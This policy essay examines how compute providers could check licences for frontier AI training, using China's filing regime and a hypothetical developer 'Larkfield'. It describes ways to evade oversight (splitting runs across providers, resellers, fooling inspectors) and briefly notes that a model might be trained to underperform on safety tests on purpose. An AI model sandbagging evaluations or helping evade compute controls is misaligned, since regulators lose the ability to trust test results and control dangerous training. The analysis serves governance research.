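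By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and either the model's filing number or the app's own registration number, so an app can comply while showing a number that belongs to another company.

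China also has an older register of algorithms, such as those that recommend videos. ChinaTalk found that registration was largely a formality, whereas the authorities test generative models directly, often in several rounds. It also found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing, and some of its sources contradicted one another.

The main criteria for these filings are now in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) calls the standard a de facto benchmark. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English.

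The 2024 document required a company to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it was supposed to answer.

Officials can run a test like this because the government decides which answers are acceptable. If it wants chatbots to refuse a question about a political leader, a tester can ask the question and see whether they refuse. But a government can't decree whether Heron would help an amateur make a virus. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for that danger, since a model could give 100 useful answers about making viruses and still pass.

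The filing process takes three to six months, according to *CAC Filing System*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its competitors what to do, guessed at the changes and passed on the second attempt, months after it had started. If a developer reserved 20,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour before applying for a licence, each day of waiting would cost it $1.2 million.

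Even a careful test goes out of date, because companies update their chatbots often. CAC's notice records a change to only one filing in September and October 2026, so many updates apparently don't change the register entry. A store that checks the filing number may therefore be relying on a test of an earlier model.

Some companies skip the process. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) describes ten enforcement cases from September 2025, one of which concerned the security assessment for deep synthesis. By July 2026 the first stage of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists by October. The total shows that many products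 that broke the rules got past the checks, though not how many lacked a filing, since it probably includes products with other faults.

### Who decides what

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Are the website owner's papers clear and consistent? | The host, and then the provincial administration |
| May the website open? | The provincial administration |
| Does this domain have a filing, and does the filing name this host? | The host |
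| Does a chatbot give acceptable answers? | The developer tests it, and CAC decides |
| Does an app with generative AI have the assessment and filing it needs? | The app store |
| Does an app really use the model it names? | The store may ask, but often cannot see |

The ministry's rules also require the host to report harmful information and supervise its customers as the authorities direct, so its job is not purely clerical. But it can check filings on an enormous scale without judging content. This is good evidence that cloud companies could check compute licences, though no US rule yet requires them to.

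China's filing system is much weaker evidence that a government can issue a licence worth checking. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, but according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, many of its requirements apply to only some of those risks, and the strictest tests concern politically sensitive content. The 2024 document included a brief passage, without details, telling developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft of the national standard left that passage out.

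The filing also comes too late to control training. A company must file when it offers a service to the public, and app stores must check the filing. A Chinese version of Larkfield could rent its chips, train Heron and let its staff use the model without having to file.

### Censorship through the same checks

Checks like these also make it easier for a government to silence people. During a website's annual review, the authorities responsible for news, public security, culture and several other fields can object to the site. If the owner doesn't make the changes they want, the provincial administration can close the site and cancel its filing. The host must then cut the site off, even if the host disagrees. Because the filing ties each site to a named person whose face and identity papers the host has checked, some people probably decide not to publish.

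App stores are equally useful for censorship. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese store after the CAC ordered it to on national security grounds. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes control of information as the government's top priority and notes that AI companies face lighter upfront duties for other risks.

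Officials in any country could abuse a compute licence in the same way. A provider that only checks credentials might not notice that a licensing decision was political. If officials refused Larkfield a licence because Heron criticised the government, the provider would see only that Larkfield had no licence.

Having providers judge safety themselves would give little protection, since a company that needs the government's permission to operate is unlikely to defy it. A law could give more protection by listing the safety grounds on which the regulator may refuse a licence, requiring written reasons, and letting the developer appeal to an independent court. Political refusals might also be easier to spot among a few dozen AI developers than among millions of website owners. But each refusal would matter more, because a government that controlled which companies could train large models would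 influence what many people read.

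## How a compute licence check would work, step by step

No US agency licenses the training of AI models, so American compute providers have no licence to check yet. The checks on prescriptions, radioactive material and websites have most of the parts a compute licence would need. Suppose the United States had an AI regulator with an online registry, and the regulator had read Larkfield's safety case and approved the ten weeks of training, starting on 1 March.

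### What the licence contains

| Field | Larkfield's licence | What the provider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Larkfield, with its company registration number | The customer named in the contract |
| Run or model | Further training of Heron, starting from the version Larkfield tested in January | Larkfield's own description of the job |
| Compute limit | 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, on no more than 20,000 chips at once | Billing and usage records |
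| Sites | One data centre in Ohio | The location of the chips it has assigned |
| Conditions | Only Larkfield's staff may use the model, and Larkfield must repeat the virus test after five weeks | The regulator's note that the test took place; the provider cannot see who uses the model |
| Expiry | 31 May | The dates of the order |
| Issuer's signature | The regulator's digital signature | The regulator's published key |

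The provider can check the holder, the limit, the site and the dates against its own records, but without looking at Larkfield's code or data it can't tell whether its chips are training Heron or a different model of the same size. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, but say that providers cannot yet act against a particular model without that kind of access. In practice, the licence would let Larkfield use a set amount of computing power at one site until a set date. If Larkfield secretly trained something else, an inspector would have to discover it or a whistleblower would have to report it.

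### From the order to an appeal

1. **Request.** Larkfield orders 20,000 chips for 70 days and gives its licence number. The size of the order triggers the check.
2. **Registry lookup.** The provider reads the entry in the regulator's registry and ignores any copy that Larkfield sends, since sellers of radioactive material have accepted forged ones.
3. **Match to customer.** The provider compares the entry with the contract. If Larkfield had ordered 60,000 chips, the provider would stop here.
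4. **Reservation.** The provider enters the order in the registry, which deducts it from the licence. Larkfield can't then use the same allowance with a second provider.
5. **Metering.** The provider counts the operations every day.
6. **Alert.** At 80% of the limit, the provider warns Larkfield and the regulator.
7. **Renewal.** If Larkfield needs more time or computing power, it applies to the regulator.
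8. **Revocation.** The regulator changes the entry and notifies every provider that has a reservation under the licence. The provider pauses the job and keeps the half-trained model, in case the regulator changes its mind.
9. **Appeal.** Larkfield appeals to the regulator and then to a court.

Heim and colleagues also mention measures gentler than a pause, such as slowing a job until the required approvals arrive. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, the regulator would normally have to warn Larkfield in writing and give it a chance to comply before revoking the licence. The regulator could skip the warning if Larkfield had wilfully broken the terms or if public safety required it. The provider would take no part in this dispute and would act on the licence status shown in the registry that day.

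### Counting the operations

The provider can estimate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on the job. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. For 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 34% utilization for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the formula gives about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations.

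That is slightly over the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Heim and colleagues' estimate that reaching the threshold takes 60,000 H100 chips therefore looks too high, since they assumed the same utilization and 90 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold, and 60,000 would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate would be right for a chip with a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

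The formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations for Larkfield's run instead of 2.6 × 10²⁵, which would put the run well over SB 1047's threshold for further training rather than just under it.

Billing records give only an upper limit on the number of operations, because they don't show how much of the chips' capacity was used. At 100% utilization, which no real training run achieves, Larkfield's order would come to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about three times the likely figure.

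If the provider assumed 34% utilization instead of measuring it, it could miss a breach. Suppose Larkfield's engineers improved their software and raised utilization to 40%. The run would reach 80% of the licensed limit on day 53 and the full limit on day 66, but on day 70 the provider would still think Larkfield was under the limit. If the provider measured utilization, it would send the alert on day 53, and Larkfield would have about 13 days to ask for an extension or plan an earlier finish.

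Heim and colleagues describe several ways to measure a customer's compute use. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the provider can also look at memory traffic, network traffic and power draw. But some customers rent bare machines and run all the software themselves, so the provider may have only the network and power readings. Ansari adds that chip makers designed the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they offer weak protection against customers who want to cheat.

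Writing the limit in chip-hours would avoid the problem, but the regulator would have to accept that a skilled team might get more training out of the same hours.

### When the registry is down

The rule also has to cover what the provider does if it can't reach the registry. Suppose the registry fails for two days.

| Default | A properly licensed customer | A customer whose licence the regulator has just revoked |
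|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the registry is back | Loses two days; for an order like Larkfield's, $2.4 million of chip time | Gets no chips |
| Supply now and check later | Loses nothing | Trains for two days, about 3% of a run like Larkfield's |
| Use the last saved entry for up to three days | Loses nothing if the provider has a saved entry; otherwise waits | Trains for two days if the provider has a saved entry |

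If providers supplied compute while the registry was down and checked licences afterwards, a developer without a licence would have a reason to attack the registry, or to wait for an outage and hope for another. The immediate risk seems small, because two days of training achieve little and the provider can still cut the customer off. If providers instead refused everyone during an outage, an attacker could deliberately cause the kind of delay that iPLEDGE's new website caused by accident.

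During an outage, the best rule is probably to make new orders wait and let running jobs continue on the saved entry. Suppliers of controlled drugs already use saved lists of revoked certificates, and each list expires after a set time. The regulator should also be able to phone a provider about an urgent revocation, so that an outage doesn't delay it.

### Split runs, resellers and private data centres

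Suppose the law requires a licence only above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that wants to train on 40,000 chips for 90 days could rent them for 30 days from each of three providers, moving the partly trained model between them. Each provider would count only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so none would ask for a licence.

Heim and colleagues therefore recommend watching the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 40,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ in about 85 days, so the first provider could flag the order before the job began. This gives less warning if the developer uses several providers at once. But Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold sits just above current models, a developer would have to split the next generation's training among more than ten large providers to hide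 it, and there may not be that many.

This works for a model far above the threshold but not for one slightly above it, whose training a developer could split between two providers. A registry with reservations would catch the split if providers also had to enter smaller orders, for example everything above 10²⁵ operations. Because each provider would see only how much of the customer's allowance was left, the registry would also avoid some of the trade-secret and competition-law problems that Heim and colleagues foresee if providers exchange customer information directly.

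Resellers create a different problem. If a reseller rents 20,000 chips and passes them on to Larkfield, the provider's contract names the reseller, not Larkfield. Chip sales are similar. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a few big distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and tracking every chip through them isn't feasible. Rented chips are easier to track because they stay in the provider's building. A rule could forbid providers from supplying a large cluster unless the licence names the company that will use the cluster.

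The paper also lists audits of the capacity that cloud companies assign to each customer, and rates them moderately effective. Such audits could catch a provider that left an order out of the registry. The paper proposes them for the US export-control agency, but the agency does not yet have a system for accrediting outside auditors.

A developer with its own data centre has no provider to check its licence. Heim and colleagues say such companies shouldn't escape the rules by calling their use internal, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. But inspectors can be fooled. The same paper on chip exports describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and having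 one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm.

Those inspectors were looking for chips they expected to find. An inspector enforcing a compute limit would also have to look for extra chips, which might be in another building. One partial remedy is to measure how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a fast response shows that the chip is near the server. This would help confirm the site on the licence, but only for chips the regulator already knew about.

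### A bad test result in week five

Suppose Larkfield repeats the virus test after five weeks and Heron scores 53%, above both the forecast of 42% and the danger threshold of 50%. Larkfield reports the result, the regulator suspends the licence, and the provider pauses the job without having to judge the virus risk itself.

But if Larkfield didn't report the result, the registry would still show a valid licence. The regulator could prevent this by issuing a first licence for only five weeks and renewing it after seeing the result. Without a report, the licence would expire, which any provider could spot. But if the chips stood idle for a week while the regulator decided, the delay would waste $8.4 million of chip time.

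US law might undo this arrangement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence doesn't expire until the agency decides. Larkfield could apply in week four and still be training in week six, whatever the test showed, unless the regulator suspended the licence. A law creating compute licences would need to include an exception to prevent this.

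The check also does little about changes made to a model after the main run. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that further training with little computing power can change what a model can do without crossing any threshold. For example, Larkfield could spend a week training Heron on virology papers with 200 chips. At 34% utilization, that is about 4 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the main run. A provider would have no reason to ask about such a small order, so Larkfield itself would have to test Heron again and report the change.

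### Chips that check the licence themselves

Some researchers want to build the check into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could block any computation above a certain size unless it had an unexpired licence. If someone tried to open the case, the second processor would erase its secret keys, and it could also be set to disable the chip permanently.

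This would help with private data centres and resellers, because the check would go wherever the chip went. The second processors could also communicate with one another to add up the compute used by a run spread over many chips, and confirm that it stayed below a limit without revealing the exact amount.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could stop working if it went without a software update for, say, three months, though they would let the interval vary. This keeps the strict default of refusing service but adds a long grace period. An outage of a few days would do no harm, but a revocation that depended on the update could take three months to reach a chip that its owner kept offline.

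Ansari describes another design that spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Neither design is close to use. Ansari found no working prototypes of this kind of metering and cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Developers could keep using older chips in the meantime.

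Whoever controlled the software would also have great power. Petrie and colleagues say the chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could agree on them. A government that could switch off chips remotely would no longer need a provider's cooperation to deny someone compute for political reasons.

### Proving that a test took place

Heim and colleagues hope that a protected area on a chip could be used to prove selected facts about a customer's work. Many AI chips, including the H100, already have such an area.

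Larkfield could use it for the test in week five. Heron would answer the 200 questions inside the protected area, and the chip would sign a statement giving the score and digital fingerprints of the model and the test. The provider's software could check the signature in seconds, without access to Heron. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not yet fully tested such methods in commercial use.

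The signature would prove that this version of Heron had scored 53% on those questions, but not that the questions were a good measure of danger. If the score was low, Larkfield might also have trained Heron to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". They think their hardware might be able to show that no such training took place, but that this would be hard to do without exposing the developer's secrets.

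They also suggest that chips could require tests during training and stop running if the model scored too high. That would remove the need to trust Larkfield to report its result, but someone would still have to choose the questions and the 50% threshold.

### Who would issue the licence

Licensing shifts the problem of lacking expertise from the compute provider to the regulator, but the regulator should be able to see more than the provider can, because it could have legal powers to demand Larkfield's test logs and question its staff. Even with expertise and access, it might not reach a confident answer, since METR's specialists still had a wide range of estimates after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A regulator that was unsure could license part of a run and then check again, as it would with the five-week licence.

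A single issuer also prevents developers from trying one provider after another until one approves their safety case. Suppose each of twelve providers had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad case. If their mistakes were independent, a developer that tried all twelve would have a 72% chance of getting at least one approval. A regulator that wrongly approved 30% of bad cases would still stop more of them, as long as developers couldn't keep resubmitting the same case. However, every provider would act on the regulator's mistakes, so no other provider's decision could limit their effect.

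One candidate is an industry body. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), leading AI companies have proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. It could probably pay for specialists more easily than a government agency. But the brokers' body gets its money from the firms it oversees, and an AI version might too. Google and Microsoft could then help fund the body that licensed their competitors and customers.

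The government already tests some models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on such reviews, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

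### A decision that providers cannot look up

The pause came as the government was setting up a new process under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

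The NSA's decisions would be of limited use to a compute provider even if officials published them. They concern hacking, so they would not cover Larkfield's claim about viruses. They also record that a model is powerful, which doesn't show whether anyone should supply chips for it.

Officials finished the framework for this testing in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Officials will not disclose which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses or how they reach their conclusions, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reported that the government released 132 pages of records in September after a lawsuit. The government later declined to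 produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like an approval before the framework was finished. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the sequence critically in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July the press reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch.

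A provider checking this clearance would have had to rely on news stories, which could have told it the developer and the model. There was no public entry with conditions, an expiry date or a signature. Microsoft, which is both a developer and a compute provider, was among the companies that reviewed the framework with officials in August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company that only rents out chips may know no more about the framework than the public does.

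The government has good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. But it could publish its decisions without publishing the test. Pharmacists can look up a doctor's DEA registration without seeing the agency's file on the doctor, and a compute registry could work the same way.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier models, some of which would let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to enter frontier models in a public register and give the NSA access 21 days before release. As King & Spalding note, it would not require the government's approval. A provider that checked the register would therefore learn only that the developer had signed up.

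## What liability does to a provider that cannot judge

As long as developers have no licence that a provider can check, a legislature might prefer the simpler rule of penalising any provider that supplies chips to a developer that breaches its safety duties. The provider would then have to work out for itself how to avoid the penalty.

Legal scholars have studied such rules since the 1980s. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examined gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual examples are the accountants and lawyers of a company that commits fraud.

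### When a gatekeeper should be liable

Kraakman proposed four conditions for imposing this liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
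4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties on developers would deter some breaches. Early arguments for making internet companies liable concerned users who were anonymous and often too poor to pay damages. By contrast, the regulator knows where to find Larkfield, which can afford an $84 million order. But a pandemic that someone started with Heron's help could cost far more than Larkfield owns. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses an economic model of online platforms and finds that platform liability is unnecessary if the firms using the platform can pay for all the harm they do. If they can't, making the platform pay the rest gives it more reason to raise its prices and audit those firms. By that reasoning, the case for provider liability is strong for disasters and weak for a late test report, where a fine on Larkfield would be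 enough.

Providers mostly have too little reason to act on their own, because they earn money from the run and would bear little of the harm. Their reliability is more doubtful. A provider can switch off its chips, but Larkfield could go to another provider, another country or its own data centre, so the third condition holds only if the rule covers nearly everyone with enough chips and providers are willing to act. Tuch (2017) warns in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

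A credential check and a substantive review differ most in how long they take. A provider can find a missing licence in minutes, whereas METR's specialists needed weeks for a single question about Anthropic.

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who act as bouncers from those who act as chaperones. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away people who seem bad by some simple measure, while a chaperone has a deep, continuing relationship with a client and influences what the client does. Lawyers and accountants can be chaperones because their job is to know the rules that bind their clients. A provider checking licences is a bouncer. Even over a ten-week rental, the provider learns how Larkfield uses chips but very little about Heron.

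### Why liable companies refuse lawful customers

Kraakman also took into account the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent people. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, Hamdani (2002) explained why these burdens can become too heavy under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was.

In Hamdani's example, one in ten photographs on a website infringes copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and each infringing one brings a penalty of 1,000. The owner can choose between two screening technologies, each costing 20 per photograph. Technology A catches half the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Technology B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones.

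An owner who runs her own server gains an average of 120 per photograph with A and 110 with B, so she chooses A. A hosting company that runs the server for a fixed fee loses nothing when a photograph disappears, so it counts only the price of screening and the penalties, which come to 70 with A and 60 with B. It chooses B, and the owner loses lawful photographs.

A compute provider has more reason to be careful about refusing customers, because it loses a sale each time. Hamdani thought auction sites had incentives close to their users' for a similar reason, since their fees rise with the sale price. But the provider still ignores any value the run has to Larkfield and Heron's future users beyond the price of the chips.

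Liability can also drive out lawful customers by raising prices. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will charge more to cover their risk, and that the only clients who leave may be the law-abiding ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of a provider's 100 customers are in breach and each breach costs the provider $500 million. The provider has to add $25 million to every bill. If 40 compliant customers leave because of the higher price, the remaining 60 have to cover the same 5 breaches, and the surcharge rises to about $42 million. A developer that saved $50 million by skipping its safety tests could still afford that. In Hua and Spier's model, however, higher prices can help deter harmful firms. Which effect is larger depends on whether careful or careless developers are willing to pay more, and nobody has measured that for AI.

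### The provider's choice

In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, Grimmelmann (2023) describes a model, developed with the economist Pengfei Zhang, of a platform that knows only how likely each post is to be harmful. The platform can remove a post, leave it up, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. A compute provider that is unsure about a customer faces much the same choice.

Let *p* be the provider's estimate of the chance that a developer is non-compliant, meaning that it has not met its safety duties. Let *C* be what the provider loses by refusing a compliant developer, and *L* what it loses, mostly in penalties, by serving a non-compliant one. On average, refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, and serving costs *p* × *L*. Refusing is cheaper when

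*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose 5% of runs are non-compliant and *C* is $100 million. (These figures and those in the examples below are invented.) If *L* is $500 million, the provider should refuse any developer that is more than 16.7% likely to be non-compliant. If *L* is $5 billion, that threshold falls to 2.0%.

A reviewer with no skill learns nothing from reading a safety case, so its estimate stays at 5% for every customer. It serves everyone at the lower penalty and refuses everyone at the higher one, switching when *L* is $1.9 billion. No penalty will make this reviewer treat a safe developer differently from a dangerous one.

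Suppose the reviewer flags 90% of non-compliant developers and, by mistake, 10% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the reviewer flags 45 of the 50 non-compliant developers and 95 of the 950 compliant ones, so a flagged developer has a 32% chance of being non-compliant (45 out of 140). Of the 860 that pass, 5 are non-compliant, or 0.6%. Since 32% is above both thresholds and 0.6% is below both, the provider refuses the flagged developers and serves the rest, whichever penalty applies.

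A reviewer with a little skill at judging compliance may be no more useful than one with none. If 5% of developers are non-compliant, and a reviewer flags 60% of those and 40% of the compliant ones, the chance that a developer is non-compliant is only 7.3% after a flag, compared with 3.4% after a pass.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | What the provider does if *L* is $500 million | What it does if *L* is $5 billion |
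|---|---|---|
| No skill | Serves all 1,000 developers, including 50 non-compliant ones | Refuses all 1,000, including 950 compliant ones |
| Catches 60%, with 40% false alarms | The same | The same |
| Catches 90%, with 10% false alarms | Serves 855 compliant and 5 non-compliant developers | The same |

With the weaker reviewer, the provider would pay for 1,000 reviews and ignore them all. The reviews would affect its decisions only if *L* were between about $1.3 billion and $2.9 billion, and a legislature is unlikely to set *L* in that range except by luck.

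In Takáts's model, banks that face a high penalty report everyone. A compute provider in that position would refuse to serve anyone. Much of the harm would fall on the developers it refused, as it fell on pain patients when pharmacies turned them away.

The penalty a provider actually faces may also be smaller than the one in the statute. If regulators discover only one breach in ten, a $5 billion penalty has an expected cost of $500 million, and the unskilled provider goes back to serving everyone. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a small provider worth $300 million would refuse only above 25%, however large the official penalty. A very high penalty could therefore make the big providers refuse everyone, while their customers moved to a small provider with the least expertise and the least to lose.

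### Trying several providers

Even the skilled reviewer's 10% miss rate leaves room for shopping around. If providers' mistakes are independent, a non-compliant developer that tries five of them has a 41% chance of getting chips:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because the providers would read the same safety case and might hire reviewers with the same training. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, trying five providers would leave the chance at 10%, the same as trying one. Tuch makes a related point about business deals with several gatekeepers, where each gatekeeper's power to deter fraud may depend on what the others do.

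Providers could make shopping around harder by telling one another whom they had refused. A second provider that passed Larkfield without knowing of an earlier flag would put the chance of non-compliance at 0.6%. If it knew of the flag, and the two reviews were independent, the flag and the pass would cancel out and leave the chance at 5%, high enough for the provider to refuse Larkfield under the $5 billion penalty. But 95 of the 140 flagged developers in the example are compliant, and a shared list would spread those mistaken flags to every provider.

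Suppose instead that a single regulator, as accurate as the skilled reviewer, decides for every provider. Of the 1,000 developers, it wrongly approves 5 and wrongly refuses 95, and those 95 can't get chips anywhere unless they win an appeal. If each developer could try five independent providers, about 20 non-compliant developers would get chips, but so would almost every compliant one. On these figures, the regulator stops about 15 more non-compliant developers but also refuses 95 compliant ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a non-compliant run does and how quickly the regulator corrects its mistakes.

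A regulator may also make the same mistake about many developers at once. If its virus test measures danger poorly, it could wrongly approve every developer with the same weakness. The credit rating agencies are a warning because, as *Intermediaries Revisited* notes, they failed to assess risks properly in the 2008 financial crisis.

But correlated mistakes can also make it less likely that any non-compliant developer is approved. Suppose 50 non-compliant developers each have a 10% chance of approval. If the mistakes are independent, at least one developer will almost certainly be approved. If one faulty test decides all 50 cases, there is a 90% chance that none are approved and a 10% chance that all are. The average is five either way. A government that feared a single catastrophic model might prefer the single test, while one that feared many simultaneous failures would want different tests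 and more than one team of reviewers.

### Four legal standards

| Standard | When the provider pays | What a provider without expertise would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever the developer turns out to be non-compliant | Serve everyone or refuse everyone, depending on the penalty |
| Negligence | When it was less careful than a reasonable provider | Copy other providers and keep a thick file |
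| Safe harbour for good-faith reliance | When it skipped the licence check or knew the licence was false | Check the licence and serve anyone who has one |
| Red-flag duty limited to what it already sees | When it ignored a listed warning sign in its own records | Check the licence, and stop when its records contradict it |

Strict liability is easy to apply because a court needs to establish only the harm. A legislature could lower the penalty to allow for the benefits that the provider ignores. Suppose that wrongly refusing a developer costs society $400 million but costs the provider only $100 million, and that serving a non-compliant developer costs society $5 billion. Society would want the provider to refuse a developer only if the chance of non-compliance was above 7.4%. A penalty that made *L* $1.25 billion, a quarter of the harm, would give the provider the same threshold. Hamdani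 suggests such scaled-down penalties for intermediaries that lose money on each refusal, as a compute provider does. The lower penalty would stop an unskilled provider from refusing everyone, but the provider would then serve everyone, because the penalty would not improve its judgment.

Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, proposed a different limit for securities fraud. Gatekeepers could not defend themselves by showing they had been careful, but they could cap their liability at a percentage of the damages if they disclosed the cap. A 10% cap would reduce liability for a $5 billion loss to $500 million, so the unskilled provider would again switch from refusing everyone to serving everyone.

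Negligence seems fairer, but a court would have to decide what a reasonable provider does with a safety case. If the standard were what most cloud companies can do, providers would probably only have to check the licence and the order. A standard based on what METR can do would work much like strict liability, because nearly every provider would fall short of it. Providers would not know which standard applied until someone had sued, and after a disaster a court might find warnings in the safety case that few people would have noticed beforehand.

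A safe harbour removes this uncertainty. For a licensed developer, *L* falls to zero, so the provider has no reason to refuse a customer because its safety case is hard to follow. But the provider also has no reason to get better at spotting danger. De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, model a platform that builds its own imperfect filter, and argue for lifting the safe harbour that protects platforms when they promptly remove material after a complaint. Their argument applies best to a company that can improve its filter, whereas a provider that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one would first have to buy the expertise.

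A red-flag duty corrects the safe harbour's main weakness without requiring that expertise. Suppose 60% of developers that order three times their licensed number of chips are non-compliant. That is far above both thresholds, so the provider would stop the order under either penalty. It would not need to investigate, because it already has the order and the licence.

The rule should say which records the provider must keep, such as the daily count of operations it would already need for the licence check, and which conflicts in those records require it to act. If the duty instead covers everything the provider "should have known", courts may gradually extend it to the contents of the safety case, and if it covers only what the provider actually knows, managers may decide not to measure things.

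### The case for making providers judge

The best argument for a substantive duty is that providers lack expertise partly because nobody has held them liable for lacking it. Hamdani draws on the economist Steven Shavell, who showed that strict liability gives uninformed defendants a reason to get information. A company will investigate if that costs less than paying damages.

In the invented example, with an *L* of $500 million, an unskilled provider that serves everyone gains an average of $70 million per order (95% of $100 million, minus 5% of $500 million). A provider with the skilled reviewer gains $83 million, before the cost of the review. With an *L* of $5 billion, the unskilled provider refuses everyone and gains nothing, while the skilled one gains $60.5 million. Even under the lower penalty, the reviewer adds $13 million per order, so a provider with 20 such orders a year could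 spend up to $260 million a year on reviewers. That is more than three times METR's commitments of around $71 million, and so much money might attract people into the field and produce better tests.

Regulators may also be slow, or captured by the companies they oversee, and providers could act before Congress creates a licensing agency. *The New Gatekeepers* argues that making firms police other firms is a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but that a badly designed scheme would create broad, unaccountable authority. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics shows how to hold platforms accountable for harm while preserving their benefits, and that advances in AI make this more important.

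These arguments are strong where a provider can buy good judgment. For frontier models, it may be able to buy only the weaker reviewer, which adds nothing to its profit under either penalty. A provider that knew this would not hire the reviewer and would go back to serving everyone or refusing everyone. Research might eventually produce better reviewers, but a provider that paid for it would share the benefit with its competitors. A government that wants better tests could fund them directly, without penalising providers for lacking them in the meantime.

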